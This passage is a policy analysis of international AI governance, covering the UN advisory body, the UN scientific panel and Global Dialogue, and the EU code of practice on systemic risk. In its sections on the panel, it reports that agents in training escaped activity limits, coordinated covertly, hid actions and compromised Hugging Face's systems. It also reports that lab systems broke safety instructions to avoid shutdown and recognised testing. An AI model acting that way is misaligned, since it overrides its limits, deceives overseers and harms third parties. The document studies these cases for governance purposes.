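| Environmental harm | 55% | Present |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | Present |
| Harm to workers | 52% | Both |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | 42% | Catastrophic |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems, such as market crashes | 38% | Both |

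Two-thirds of the experts surveyed were worried about discrimination, and fewer than half about autonomous actions. The question covered only the period to November 2025, so the survey measures which harms experts expected to grow soon, not which they thought would be worst. Someone who expected a small chance of losing control of AI in the 2030s could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The results therefore give weaker support than they first appear to for governments starting with present harms.

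The survey also had no separate question about some catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Respondents worried about either would probably have chosen malicious use by non-state actors, which ranked fourth. That category also covers ordinary crime, so the results don't show how many of the 72 per cent had a catastrophe in mind.

On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents from outside the Western group rated their concern about unintended autonomous actions at 3.28 on average, against 2.95 for those inside it, so the results do not support the idea that loss of control mainly worries Western experts. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 areas, with an especially large gap on discrimination (4.21 against 3.61). The body concludes that a narrow group of experts would miss some people's concerns, and its figures support this for both present and catastrophic risks.

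The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved two concerns from the bottom of the table, autonomous action and many systems working together. It happened after the survey's 18-month period had ended, so it does not prove the experts wrong, but it shows how quickly a low-ranked concern can become a documented harm.

### Unequal access and representation

The interests of poorer countries are central to the advisory body's report. The body worries that many countries will miss AI's benefits, suffer some of its harms, and have no part in writing the rules. The American and British documents treat these interests as a side issue. Biden's order aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI, and the Bletchley governments supported AI development in Africa but did not make it an objective of the summit.

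Its best-known evidence is a count of which UN members had joined seven international initiatives on AI:

- the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, a group of large economies, both from 2019;
- the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, from 2022 to 2024;
- a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence;
- a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies;
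- the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had joined none of the seven initiatives. They were 48 of the 54 countries in the African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia and Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in eastern Europe. None were in the Western group. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven.

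The second number is less informative than it looks. The seven countries are the members of the G7, and no other country could have joined every initiative because one was a G7 statement. The figure of 118 does not have this problem, because it counts countries that joined none of the initiatives. But it depends on which initiatives the body included. The body left out regional and UN initiatives, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, so the 118 countries were not absent from every discussion of AI.

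Exclusion also affects which dangers are discussed. The body argues that the major initiatives gave little attention to some subjects that matter more in certain regions, such as access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and AI in armed conflict.

The evidence on access is mixed. None of the 100 most powerful computing clusters that could train large AI models was in a developing country. The body adds that most of them lack the graphics chips that advanced AI needs, so the figure is only a rough guide. It also warns about "missing data". A model trained on few medical records from Africa may work badly there, in which case poor access directly causes a present harm.

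Better access would not solve every present harm, since a country could acquire powerful computers and use them for mass surveillance. It can also increase catastrophic risk, because spreading capable models more widely gives more people the chance to misuse them. To address these problems, the body proposes combining access with training in safety tests and governance.

### Which agenda each recommendation serves

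The body made seven recommendations, all of them about what the UN and its members should set up.

| Recommendation | Main task | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report yearly on AI's abilities, opportunities and risks, and quickly on new risks | All three |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year on rules, human rights and serious incidents | All three |
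| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and tests, and find gaps | Present and catastrophic |
| Capacity development network | Share training, computing power and data | Access |
| Global fund | Provide money and equipment to countries that cannot get them otherwise | Access |
| Data framework | Agree principles on the origin and use of training data | Access and present |
| AI office | Support the other six from within the UN Secretariat | All three |

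None of the seven recommendations deals only with catastrophic risk or only with present harms. Access is the only agenda with its own recommendations and the only one with a cost estimate. The body estimated that closing the worst gaps in access would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated equipment and services. The lower figure is 35 times what the US Congress allowed for the American AI Safety Institute in 2024.

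The shared recommendations leave the balance between the other two agendas to whoever carries them out. In the policy dialogue, for example, governments could voluntarily report incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies, which might include an attack on a power grid or a flood of deepfakes before an election. The standards exchange would look at words such as "fairness" and "safety", which the body says have no agreed definition in AI. The dialogue's proposed first topic leans towards catastrophic risk, since the AI office would begin with risk thresholds and safety frameworks, which ministers had discussed in Seoul.

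### The agency the body did not propose

Guterres had invited advice on a new international agency, and the body considered one at length but did not recommend it. It said that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that UN members had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

The best-known model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Countries that join the system promise not to build nuclear weapons, and in return get help with peaceful uses such as electricity and medicine. The body thinks the comparison fails for AI. Nuclear weapons need particular materials, cost a lot and are hard to hide, and governments control most of what goes into them. AI has many uses, private companies build much of it, and turning it into a weapon may be inexpensive and hard to detect.

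The body found partial lessons for AI governance in other fields. CERN, the European physics laboratory, shows how countries can pool money and equipment. In civil aviation, governments apply common safety standards through their own regulators. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, has no treaty and relies on peer review and damage to reputation.

The door stays open. If AI's risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", the body says, governments might need a stronger institution. It suggests three possible triggers:

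- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which it did not see in the systems of 2024.

The first and third triggers concern catastrophic risk, and the second could concern either agenda. Wrongly refused benefits and discriminatory arrests would not be a trigger, however many there were. The proposed agency would still serve both agendas once it existed, since its possible tasks include watching for grave human rights breaches and coordinating remedies for people harmed in AI safety incidents.

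The triggers are also vague. "Prospect" could mean a warning from a few scientists or a working prototype, and the body does not say who should decide. It wants the scientific panel to commission research on the question and leaves the decision to governments. Supporters of an agency could cite Bengio's warning about the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the first trigger has been met.

### Objections from both sides

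People who worry most about catastrophe can complain that the body cited the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and responded by proposing only monitoring. Their best argument is the report's own warning that by the time a threat appears, any response may come too late. The body faced what the safety report calls the evidence dilemma, and it chose to wait. The practical defence is that an agency governments refused to fund or obey would not have made anyone safer, while they might accept a panel that could warn them early.

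The rights group ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, also thought the body had missed harms. In response to the interim report, it urged the body "not to understate an entire category of risk", the danger to journalists and the media. It said the omission was odd in a document that claimed to start from vulnerable communities. The final list of vulnerabilities covers freedom of expression and disinformation but still has no entry for journalists.

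A broader objection is that none of the final report's seven recommendations would give people wronged by an algorithm a place to complain. The report says that accountability and remedies for harm are mostly absent from AI governance, and many people consulted had asked for both. The body listed remedies among the tasks of an agency that it decided not to propose.

The report's decision not to recommend an international AI agency therefore disappointed people worried about present harms as well as people worried about catastrophic risks. The report said little about extinction, yet it gave rights no enforceable protection, and the same was true of the later AI summits. Governments' reluctance to pay for new institutions or submit to them explains this better than the idea that attention to extinction takes attention away from rights, though a single advisory report is weak evidence for a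 general rule.

### What entered the Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader UN agreement. Two of the body's recommendations became decisions in the compact. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a later draft resolution, restates the wording of these decisions, which were to "establish a multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel" on AI and to "initiate a Global Dialogue on AI Governance".

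The Compact kept the panel's proposed name almost unchanged and made the body's "policy dialogue" a global one. On the fund, it only asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing. The Compact covers only non-military matters, so it does not address the demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The final report came out three days before leaders adopted a text that diplomats had spent months negotiating, so the match between the two does not show that the report influenced the text. The interim report had more time to influence the negotiations. The first function it proposed was building scientific consensus, and the body briefed UN members on its work in January, March and April 2024.

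Governments accepted the two proposals that required the least of them, a panel and a dialogue. These can cover every agenda without obliging a country to pay for computing power, change a law or open a laboratory to inspectors. Even so, the UN General Assembly did not settle how the two would work until 26 August 2025, in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

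## The UN scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue

The scientific panel and the yearly dialogue that world leaders agreed to in the Global Digital Compact both began work in 2026. The panel may study present harms, catastrophic risks and unequal access to AI, and nobody has told it which to prioritize. Its July 2026 report gave more pages to present harms. Its next publication, in September, was about losing control of AI agents, systems that can plan and act towards a goal by themselves.

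### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly set the rules for the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025. It asked the panel for one report a year on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and allowed it to write thematic briefs when members see a need. The members review existing research and do not run their own experiments. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can explain how well a safeguard works but cannot tell a government to adopt it.

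The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. It hears the panel's report and discusses seven subjects chosen by the Assembly: safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in countries' capacity, the social and economic effects of AI, compatibility between national rules, human rights, human oversight, and open-source AI. The list does not mention catastrophes or any particular present harm. The Assembly's stated aim is to support the UN's development goals and close digital divides. This puts access to AI first, much as the advisory body that proposed the panel did.

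The panel and the dialogue may not deal with military AI, a limit that diplomats tightened during the negotiations. In the UN General Assembly's second draft, from June 2025, the words "non-military domain" described only what the Compact covers. The fourth draft, from July, applied them to all the activities of the panel and the dialogue, and the final text kept this wording.

The panel's members interpret the limit as excluding autonomous weapons and military chemical and biological misuse. On this reading, they can study a terrorist's use of AI to make a pathogen, but not an army's. This is a large gap, since the experts in the advisory body's 2024 survey ranked states' use of AI in armed conflict second among their concerns.

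### Two votes and forty members

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote, according to its record, so the United States did not force one. When the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, however, the United States voted against. The result was 117 to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026), with Paraguay casting the other vote against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, China, Russia and European countries voted in favour, and about 70 governments did not vote.

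Members serve in a personal capacity, so American opposition did not keep Americans off the panel. The Assembly allowed at most two members per nationality, and the United States, China and Germany each have two. The 40 members come from 37 countries, including eight in Africa, a region whose governments had mostly been absent from earlier AI initiatives. Their terms run to February 2029.

The panel's members had to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. No UN official reviews or approves the panel's findings. Governments can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but they do not negotiate the text.

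### What the preliminary report covers

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. The report has small signs of haste. For example, a statistic on how many of today's jobs are new starts from 1945 in the summary and 1940 in the body.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sorts its findings into seven domains. The table classifies each domain by the dangers it describes and gives its approximate length, counted in pages from the start of that domain to the start of the next.

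| Domain | Pages | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 | Mainly background on capabilities |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | Mainly benefits |
| Economic implications | 1 | Both |
| Security, systems and environment | 3 | Both |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | Present |
| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | 2 | Present |
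| Management, governance and reliability | 3 | Both |

Two domains, which take up five of the 18 pages, deal mainly with present harms, and none deals only with catastrophic risks. Environmental damage, privacy and bias had no chapters in the 2026 edition of Bengio's other report but return briefly here. Most of the security domain is a box on the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found. Biological weapons have no domain, but the panel lists them among its evidence gaps. It writes that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

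The panel says its main topic is general-purpose AI. It presents narrow AI mostly as a source of benefits, such as screening for eye disease or forecasting food shortages, and as easier to govern where the stakes are high. This emphasis is odd because some of the worst documented injustices of the past decade, including the Dutch tax administration's accusations of fraud, came from narrow systems. The panel writes that biased AI leads to discrimination and that opaque decisions make it hard for people to get a remedy, but it gives no detailed example of a person whom an algorithm wrongly refused a loan or a benefit.

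The panel also covers human-rights assessments, which Ireland's representative had found lacking in Bengio's interim report. It describes them as established tools and cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities that led to a practical method for carrying out such assessments.

### From documented harms to the limits of control

The panel's executive summary begins with harms that have already happened, starting with sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse, and then turns to dangers that might follow. According to an estimate in the body of the report, 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025.

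The panel next discusses sycophancy, chatbots' learned tendency to give people the agreeable answers they prefer. It writes in its summary that sycophancy "has been linked to" several severe mental-health incidents, including deaths. The evidence in the body of the report is more tentative, consisting largely of lawsuits and a mother's testimony to the US Congress about her 14-year-old son. These cases show chatbots responding dangerously to people in distress, but they do not establish how far a chatbot caused a death. Whether the companies are liable is for the courts to decide.

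The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable new models in 2025. This concentration means that a few firms decide which safeguards a model has and who may use it, although it does not in itself harm anyone. The panel also fears that concentration could help authoritarian governments.

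Turning to the future, the panel writes that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", either because novices misuse the systems or because people cannot control them. It adds that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise when they are being tested, a problem the 2026 safety report had raised.

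The claim that nobody can guarantee control of AI is weaker than the claim that people will probably lose it. Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand forever either, but they can estimate the odds from long records of bridge failures. For AI agents, by contrast, the panel thinks that evaluation methods are immature and that companies mostly design the tests of their own models.

The panel also links the two parts of its argument by listing bias, sycophancy, deception and loss of control together as alignment failures, meaning cases where an AI system's behaviour departs from what people want. Bengio argued in 2023 that discrimination and loss of control have a common cause, and sycophancy is a better example for his argument. Developers wanted helpful chatbots, trained them partly on what users liked, and got chatbots that flatter. An agent that pursues a high test score in ways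 its developers did not intend fails for a similar reason. The remedies still differ, since a child's safety may depend on age limits and product liability, but these would do little to restrain an agent in a company's laboratory.

The panel's case on loss of control has two weaknesses. First, the panel says its job is to record scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and it does so for forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth, which differ enormously. The 2025 safety report recorded disagreements about loss of control, but the panel does not, and it leaves loss of control off its list of evidence gaps. Second, the panel cites the 2026 safety report for its account of alignment and the evidence dilemma, so a government should not count the two reports as independent confirmation of each other.

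### The co-chairs and the headlines

Both co-chairs spoke at the launch on 1 July, and the United Nations has published an automatic transcript. Ressa said that the dangers "are happening now". Her three headlines were that the pace of AI is not slowing, that power is concentrating and that control is not guaranteed. But she spent longest on her own experience of disinformation in the Philippines, where repeated lies had destroyed a reputation built over decades. She said generative AI makes the same methods faster, cheaper and more personal.

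Bengio began with the growing intelligence of machines, which he said gives power that reckless people could abuse. He said that nobody knows a technical way to guarantee that AI will follow instructions or laws, and that poor risk management could end in catastrophe. He mentioned companies' worries about biological risks before turning to disinformation and individual rights.

Ressa and Bengio differed more in emphasis than in content. Ressa included control among her three headlines, and Bengio included threats to democracy and rights in his account of what could go wrong. Ressa also explained why the text satisfied both of them. Forty scientists had to agree on it, so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to the panel's disclaimer, however, the report reflects only broad consensus, and not every member is expected to endorse every point.

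Coverage of the panel's report emphasized different findings. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, led with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophic harm, while Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, led with the lack of any guarantee of human control. *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, in South Africa's The Citizen, opened with AI's benefits, then put harm to users' mental health ahead of the difficulty of controlling the technology. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026) focused on the finding that countries would not share the benefits equally unless governments invested.

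In an explainer, UN News (2026) listed the present harms of online abuse, disinformation, crime and mental health, in that order, before loss of control.

The coverage gives critics of AI safety some support. The panel's report has no domain devoted to catastrophe, yet Reuters, whose stories newspapers around the world reprint, made catastrophe the headline. But the other stories show that catastrophe did not displace all other topics, and even the Reuters report mentioned misinformation and fraud.

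### The first thematic brief

In July the panel named child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance tools as possible subjects for thematic briefs. Ressa told reporters that members had discussed a brief on children. On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the panel instead published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

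The panel's summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. Without a person directing the individual steps, the agents got past limits on their activity, communicated with one another when they should have been working separately, tried to hide some of their actions, and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

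The members did not investigate the incident themselves. They relied on the two companies' disclosures, on an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and on wider research. They published the brief as an "advance unedited version", which they may still correct.

The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. It is less clear whether the incident meets this definition, which could require people to fail at all three or only one. If they must fail at all three, it does not, because people eventually stopped the agents. If one failure is enough, it could, because the agents escaped their limits. The panel does not say whether the incident qualifies. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), identifies the risk factors as a goal that conflicted with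 human intentions, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it.

The panel also distinguishes what happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that future systems will stay controllable. It says that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

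The panel gives two explanations for what has already happened. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. The two call for different remedies, because better security would contain an agent without changing what it tries to do. Including the simpler explanation also answers critics who complained in 2023 that talk of powerful machine minds lets the companies that build them escape blame.

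The panel made no recommendations. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous failures, for example through incident reporting and outside scrutiny, and left the choice of measures to governments. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, nonetheless attributes a demand to the panel in its headline. The panel's press release had encouraged this reading by quoting a member, Qinghua Lu, who said that existing safeguards needed to be adapted and new ones developed.

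### Was the incident a present harm?

The Hugging Face attack was already a present harm when the panel wrote about it, because AI agents had damaged the systems of a company that had not agreed to take part in a test. The agents were in training and evaluation, not in ordinary use by customers, but they harmed Hugging Face all the same. The attack was too small to be a catastrophe, and nothing in the panel's account suggests that it injured anyone.

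Until 2026, writers on both sides of the dispute could treat loss of control as a purely future danger. In the incident, agents caused damage by acting against their developers' wishes and resisting oversight. A permanent or worldwide loss of control, which people fear most, remains a forecast. Critics who want governments to deal with real harms first therefore have a reason to care about agents, although it is still unclear how much attention agents deserve compared with fraud or deepfakes.

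The incident was new, it crossed a company's boundary, and governments clearly needed a neutral account of it. The July report already covered sexual deepfakes and harm to children, which other organisations had been studying for years. The panel's choice to begin with this subject therefore does not show that it prefers speculation to evidence.

The order of publication still matters. By the end of September the panel's website listed only the preliminary report and this brief, so the panel had responded fastest and in most detail to AI agents, while the brief on children that Ressa mentioned had not appeared. A critic can fairly say that the harm to children was larger and better documented than the harm to Hugging Face. Briefs on child safety or the environment would be stronger evidence of balance than page counts in a preliminary report.

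Shared incident reporting, one of the practices the panel reviewed, could help address both present and catastrophic risks. The panel writes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is an argument for sharing reports. The same system could record an agent's break-in and a chatbot's dangerous advice to a child. Research into how to contain agents would not serve both purposes in this way, and it needs its own specialists.

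### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Preparations began in January and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN release, reports that governments were the only group of respondents to put capacity-building (developing the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first.

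The split was between wanting more AI and wanting safer AI, as at the AI summits. It did not separate present harms from catastrophic risks, since "safety" can mean protection from either. More than 500 submissions included requests for the process to continue after July.

In Geneva, speakers covered the benefits of AI, the gap between countries, international cooperation and human oversight. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that António Guterres asked for wider access to AI and for any future agreement to put safety first, especially for children. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, said that 99 per cent of deepfakes were reportedly sexual and that 96 per cent targeted women and girls, whereas the panel had reported that about 99 per cent of deepfake videos target women and girls. Deepfakes clearly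 target mostly women and girls, but the exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

Xinhua's account of the speeches at the Global Dialogue does not mention loss of control, although the panel presented its report there. The story is short and comes from China's state news agency, so the omission is weak evidence about what governments said over the two days.

The dialogue could not make binding decisions. Its formal product is a summary by the two co-chairs, which governments do not negotiate. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, had hoped that the dialogue would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the conference that founded the UN in 1945, but the rules for 2026 did not allow for anything that ambitious. The first chance for an agreed text is the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings"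 on priorities for governing AI internationally.

### Washington, Beijing and the developing countries

At the dialogue, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI and that governments should concentrate on building capacity, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. That definition suits developing countries that want cheap technology from any supplier, and it suits China, whose companies are competing with American ones.

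Song Haitao, one of the panel's Chinese members, gave a presentation on governance and reliability, which 王 and 陈 (2026) describe in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. He said that countries in the global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI technology, audit its safety and help set standards. A country without this capacity would struggle to find either bias in a hiring tool or dangerous abilities in a frontier model.

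The United States showed its position most clearly by voting against the panel's members, which fits the administration's refusal to sign the Paris statement and its absence from the advisory panel of the 2026 safety report. Brookings, a Washington think tank, titled its briefing for a dialogue on 23 July 2026 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries at the UN, has the most to gain from a forum where every government has an equal seat. The consultation gives only indirect evidence of its priorities. Governments ranked capacity-building first, and developing countries probably influenced that result heavily, since they are a large majority of UN members. The published ranking does not separate their responses from those of richer countries, so it cannot show how much they worry about catastrophic risks or discrimination.

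### Money and the next review

The General Assembly told Guterres to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. At the panel's launch he complained that member states often do not pay the UN in full or on time, which limits those resources.

The preliminary report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts. It also names 21 people in the secretariat, of whom nine are rapporteurs from UN bodies and only three help with editing and drafting.

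The panel has so few staff that Ryan Calo's point about finite attention applies to it even though its mandate covers everything. The members have other jobs, and each brief on one subject delays another. Their next annual report must be ready for the New York dialogue in May 2027. The General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, more than a year before the members' terms end. If it lets the panel lapse, the environment, privacy and human rights will lose the UN assessment that the safety report relied on.

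## The EU code of practice and the meaning of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act can compel companies to act, whereas the UN panel, the AI summits and the International AI Safety Report can influence governments but cannot bind companies. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers present harms and catastrophic risks in one law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the Act. The first two drafts of the code listed discrimination among the risks that all of those developers must assess, but the third draft dropped it from that list.

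### Prohibited uses, high-risk uses and general-purpose models

The Act deals with most present harms by regulating what people use AI for. It bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them unfairly because of the score. It classes a larger group as high-risk, including AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, and AI in products such as medical devices. Companies that develop high-risk systems must look for risks to fundamental rights, check their data for bias and let people oversee the system. The Dutch tax administration's risk profiles would probably have counted as high-risk, because officials used them to decide which families had to pay benefits back.

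For other uses, the Act requires only transparency. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, gives the example that companies must mark synthetic images and video as artificial. It adds that the original proposal did not cover general-purpose models, and that lawmakers included them after generative AI spread. The EU thus started with a law mainly about present harms and later added catastrophic risks.

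All developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright. Those whose models carry "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A company that breaks these rules, or the duties for high-risk systems, can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a banned use is 7 per cent or €35 million, so the heaviest penalties in the Act concern present harms.

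### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale from a model to the products that companies build on it. The International AI Safety Report uses the term differently, for risks from AI's wide spread through society.

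The EU definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so it can cover discrimination. How far it does so depends on the words "specific to". Old and simple software can also produce biased decisions, so on a strict reading discrimination is not specific to the most advanced models.

Two of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide courts but create no duties, differ in emphasis. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, a copy of the official text, gives examples of systemic risk that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content", and describes systemic risks as increasing with "model capabilities and model reach". It then lists dangers that international work has identified, including misuse, loss of control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons,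 cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "harmful bias and discrimination". Lawmakers took its phrase about control problems "relating to alignment with human intent" almost directly from the Bletchley Declaration. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111* puts more weight on capabilities. It describes systemic risks as the result of "particularly high capabilities", although it also covers models whose reach gives them a significant impact on the EU market.

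Officials need a simpler test of which models the duties cover. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the interim US threshold. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold. The people who drafted the code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

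### From six risks to four

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, while also leading the International AI Safety Report. The experts published three drafts, then a final version that was ten weeks late. The table lists the risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic under each version.

| Version | Date | Named risks | Where discrimination stood |
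|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Named |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of human oversight, large-scale manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Named |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | On a list of optional risks |
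| Final code | 10 July 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Among examples that signatories draw on when they look for further risks |

Two law firms, Akin and Latham & Watkins, list the same six risks in their accounts of the first draft. The second draft had one fewer because the experts merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gave discrimination its fullest treatment. It described "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a risk that comes from a model's tendencies. Such discrimination could arise if many organisations used a model in high-stakes automated decisions, or if developers built products on it that passed on its discriminatory patterns. The draft excluded deliberate misuse and lawful free expression. It placed privacy, child sexual abuse material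 and sexual images made without consent among additional risks that signatories only had to consider.

The third draft of the EU code of practice added discrimination to its list of optional risks. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes the list, which also covered risks to freedom of expression, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes.

The final chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, keeps the four named risks. Signatories must always assess whether their models:

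- significantly help people to carry out CBRN attacks, or cause accidents with such materials;
- could escape people's ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The wording limits the first three to catastrophic risks. The fourth, manipulation, could be a present or a catastrophic risk, and its description includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race. The final code no longer treats bias as a systemic risk by default, but it still lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk that signatories have to consider.

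### The drafters' reasons

The experts' main reason, given in the third draft, was that risks to fundamental rights were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's rules on AI systems, EU data protection law, and two laws on large online platforms and digital markets. The chairs and vice-chairs gave a second reason when they published the final chapter. In their view, the legal definition of systemic risk centers on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they asked the Commission to interpret the duties "as only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities".

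This reading has a practical advantage because a developer can look for dangerous knowledge before release, while much discrimination depends on how customers use a model. The same difference helps to explain what the American institute chose to test. When the experts selected risks for the second draft, they similarly asked whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess them. A short list also lets a few specialists concentrate on dangers that no other law covers. This is close to the argument used to defend the American order and the Bletchley Declaration for focusing new duties on frontier models.

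The legal argument is weaker than the practical one. When the experts selected risks for the December draft, their first criterion was already that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought discrimination met it. The Act did not change between December and March, so the experts must have changed their interpretation or their priorities.

The final code also applies the criterion unevenly. Signatories must assess the four named risks without asking whether they are specific to high-impact capabilities, but they must ask this of every other risk. If smaller and older models eventually become able to help someone develop a pathogen, that danger will no longer be specific to the most advanced models, but signatories will still have to assess it. That is sensible, but it means the experts could have chosen to name discrimination too.

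### Objections from civil society

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group with a European office, made the most detailed legal case in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The paper argues that the Act already limits the duties to models above a threshold, and that the experts added a second condition by requiring each risk to come from the models' advanced capabilities. It would also judge risks by scale, because a bias in one model can reach thousands of products even if the bias is not new.

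CDT also disputes the claim that discrimination is unrelated to capability. It cites a study in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. One study of one dialect does not establish a general rule, but it gives signatories a reason to check whether a new model's bias has grown with its abilities.

It also points to an inconsistency. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the third draft, a company would have to report a grave case of discrimination by its model, even though it had no obligation to look for the problem beforehand.

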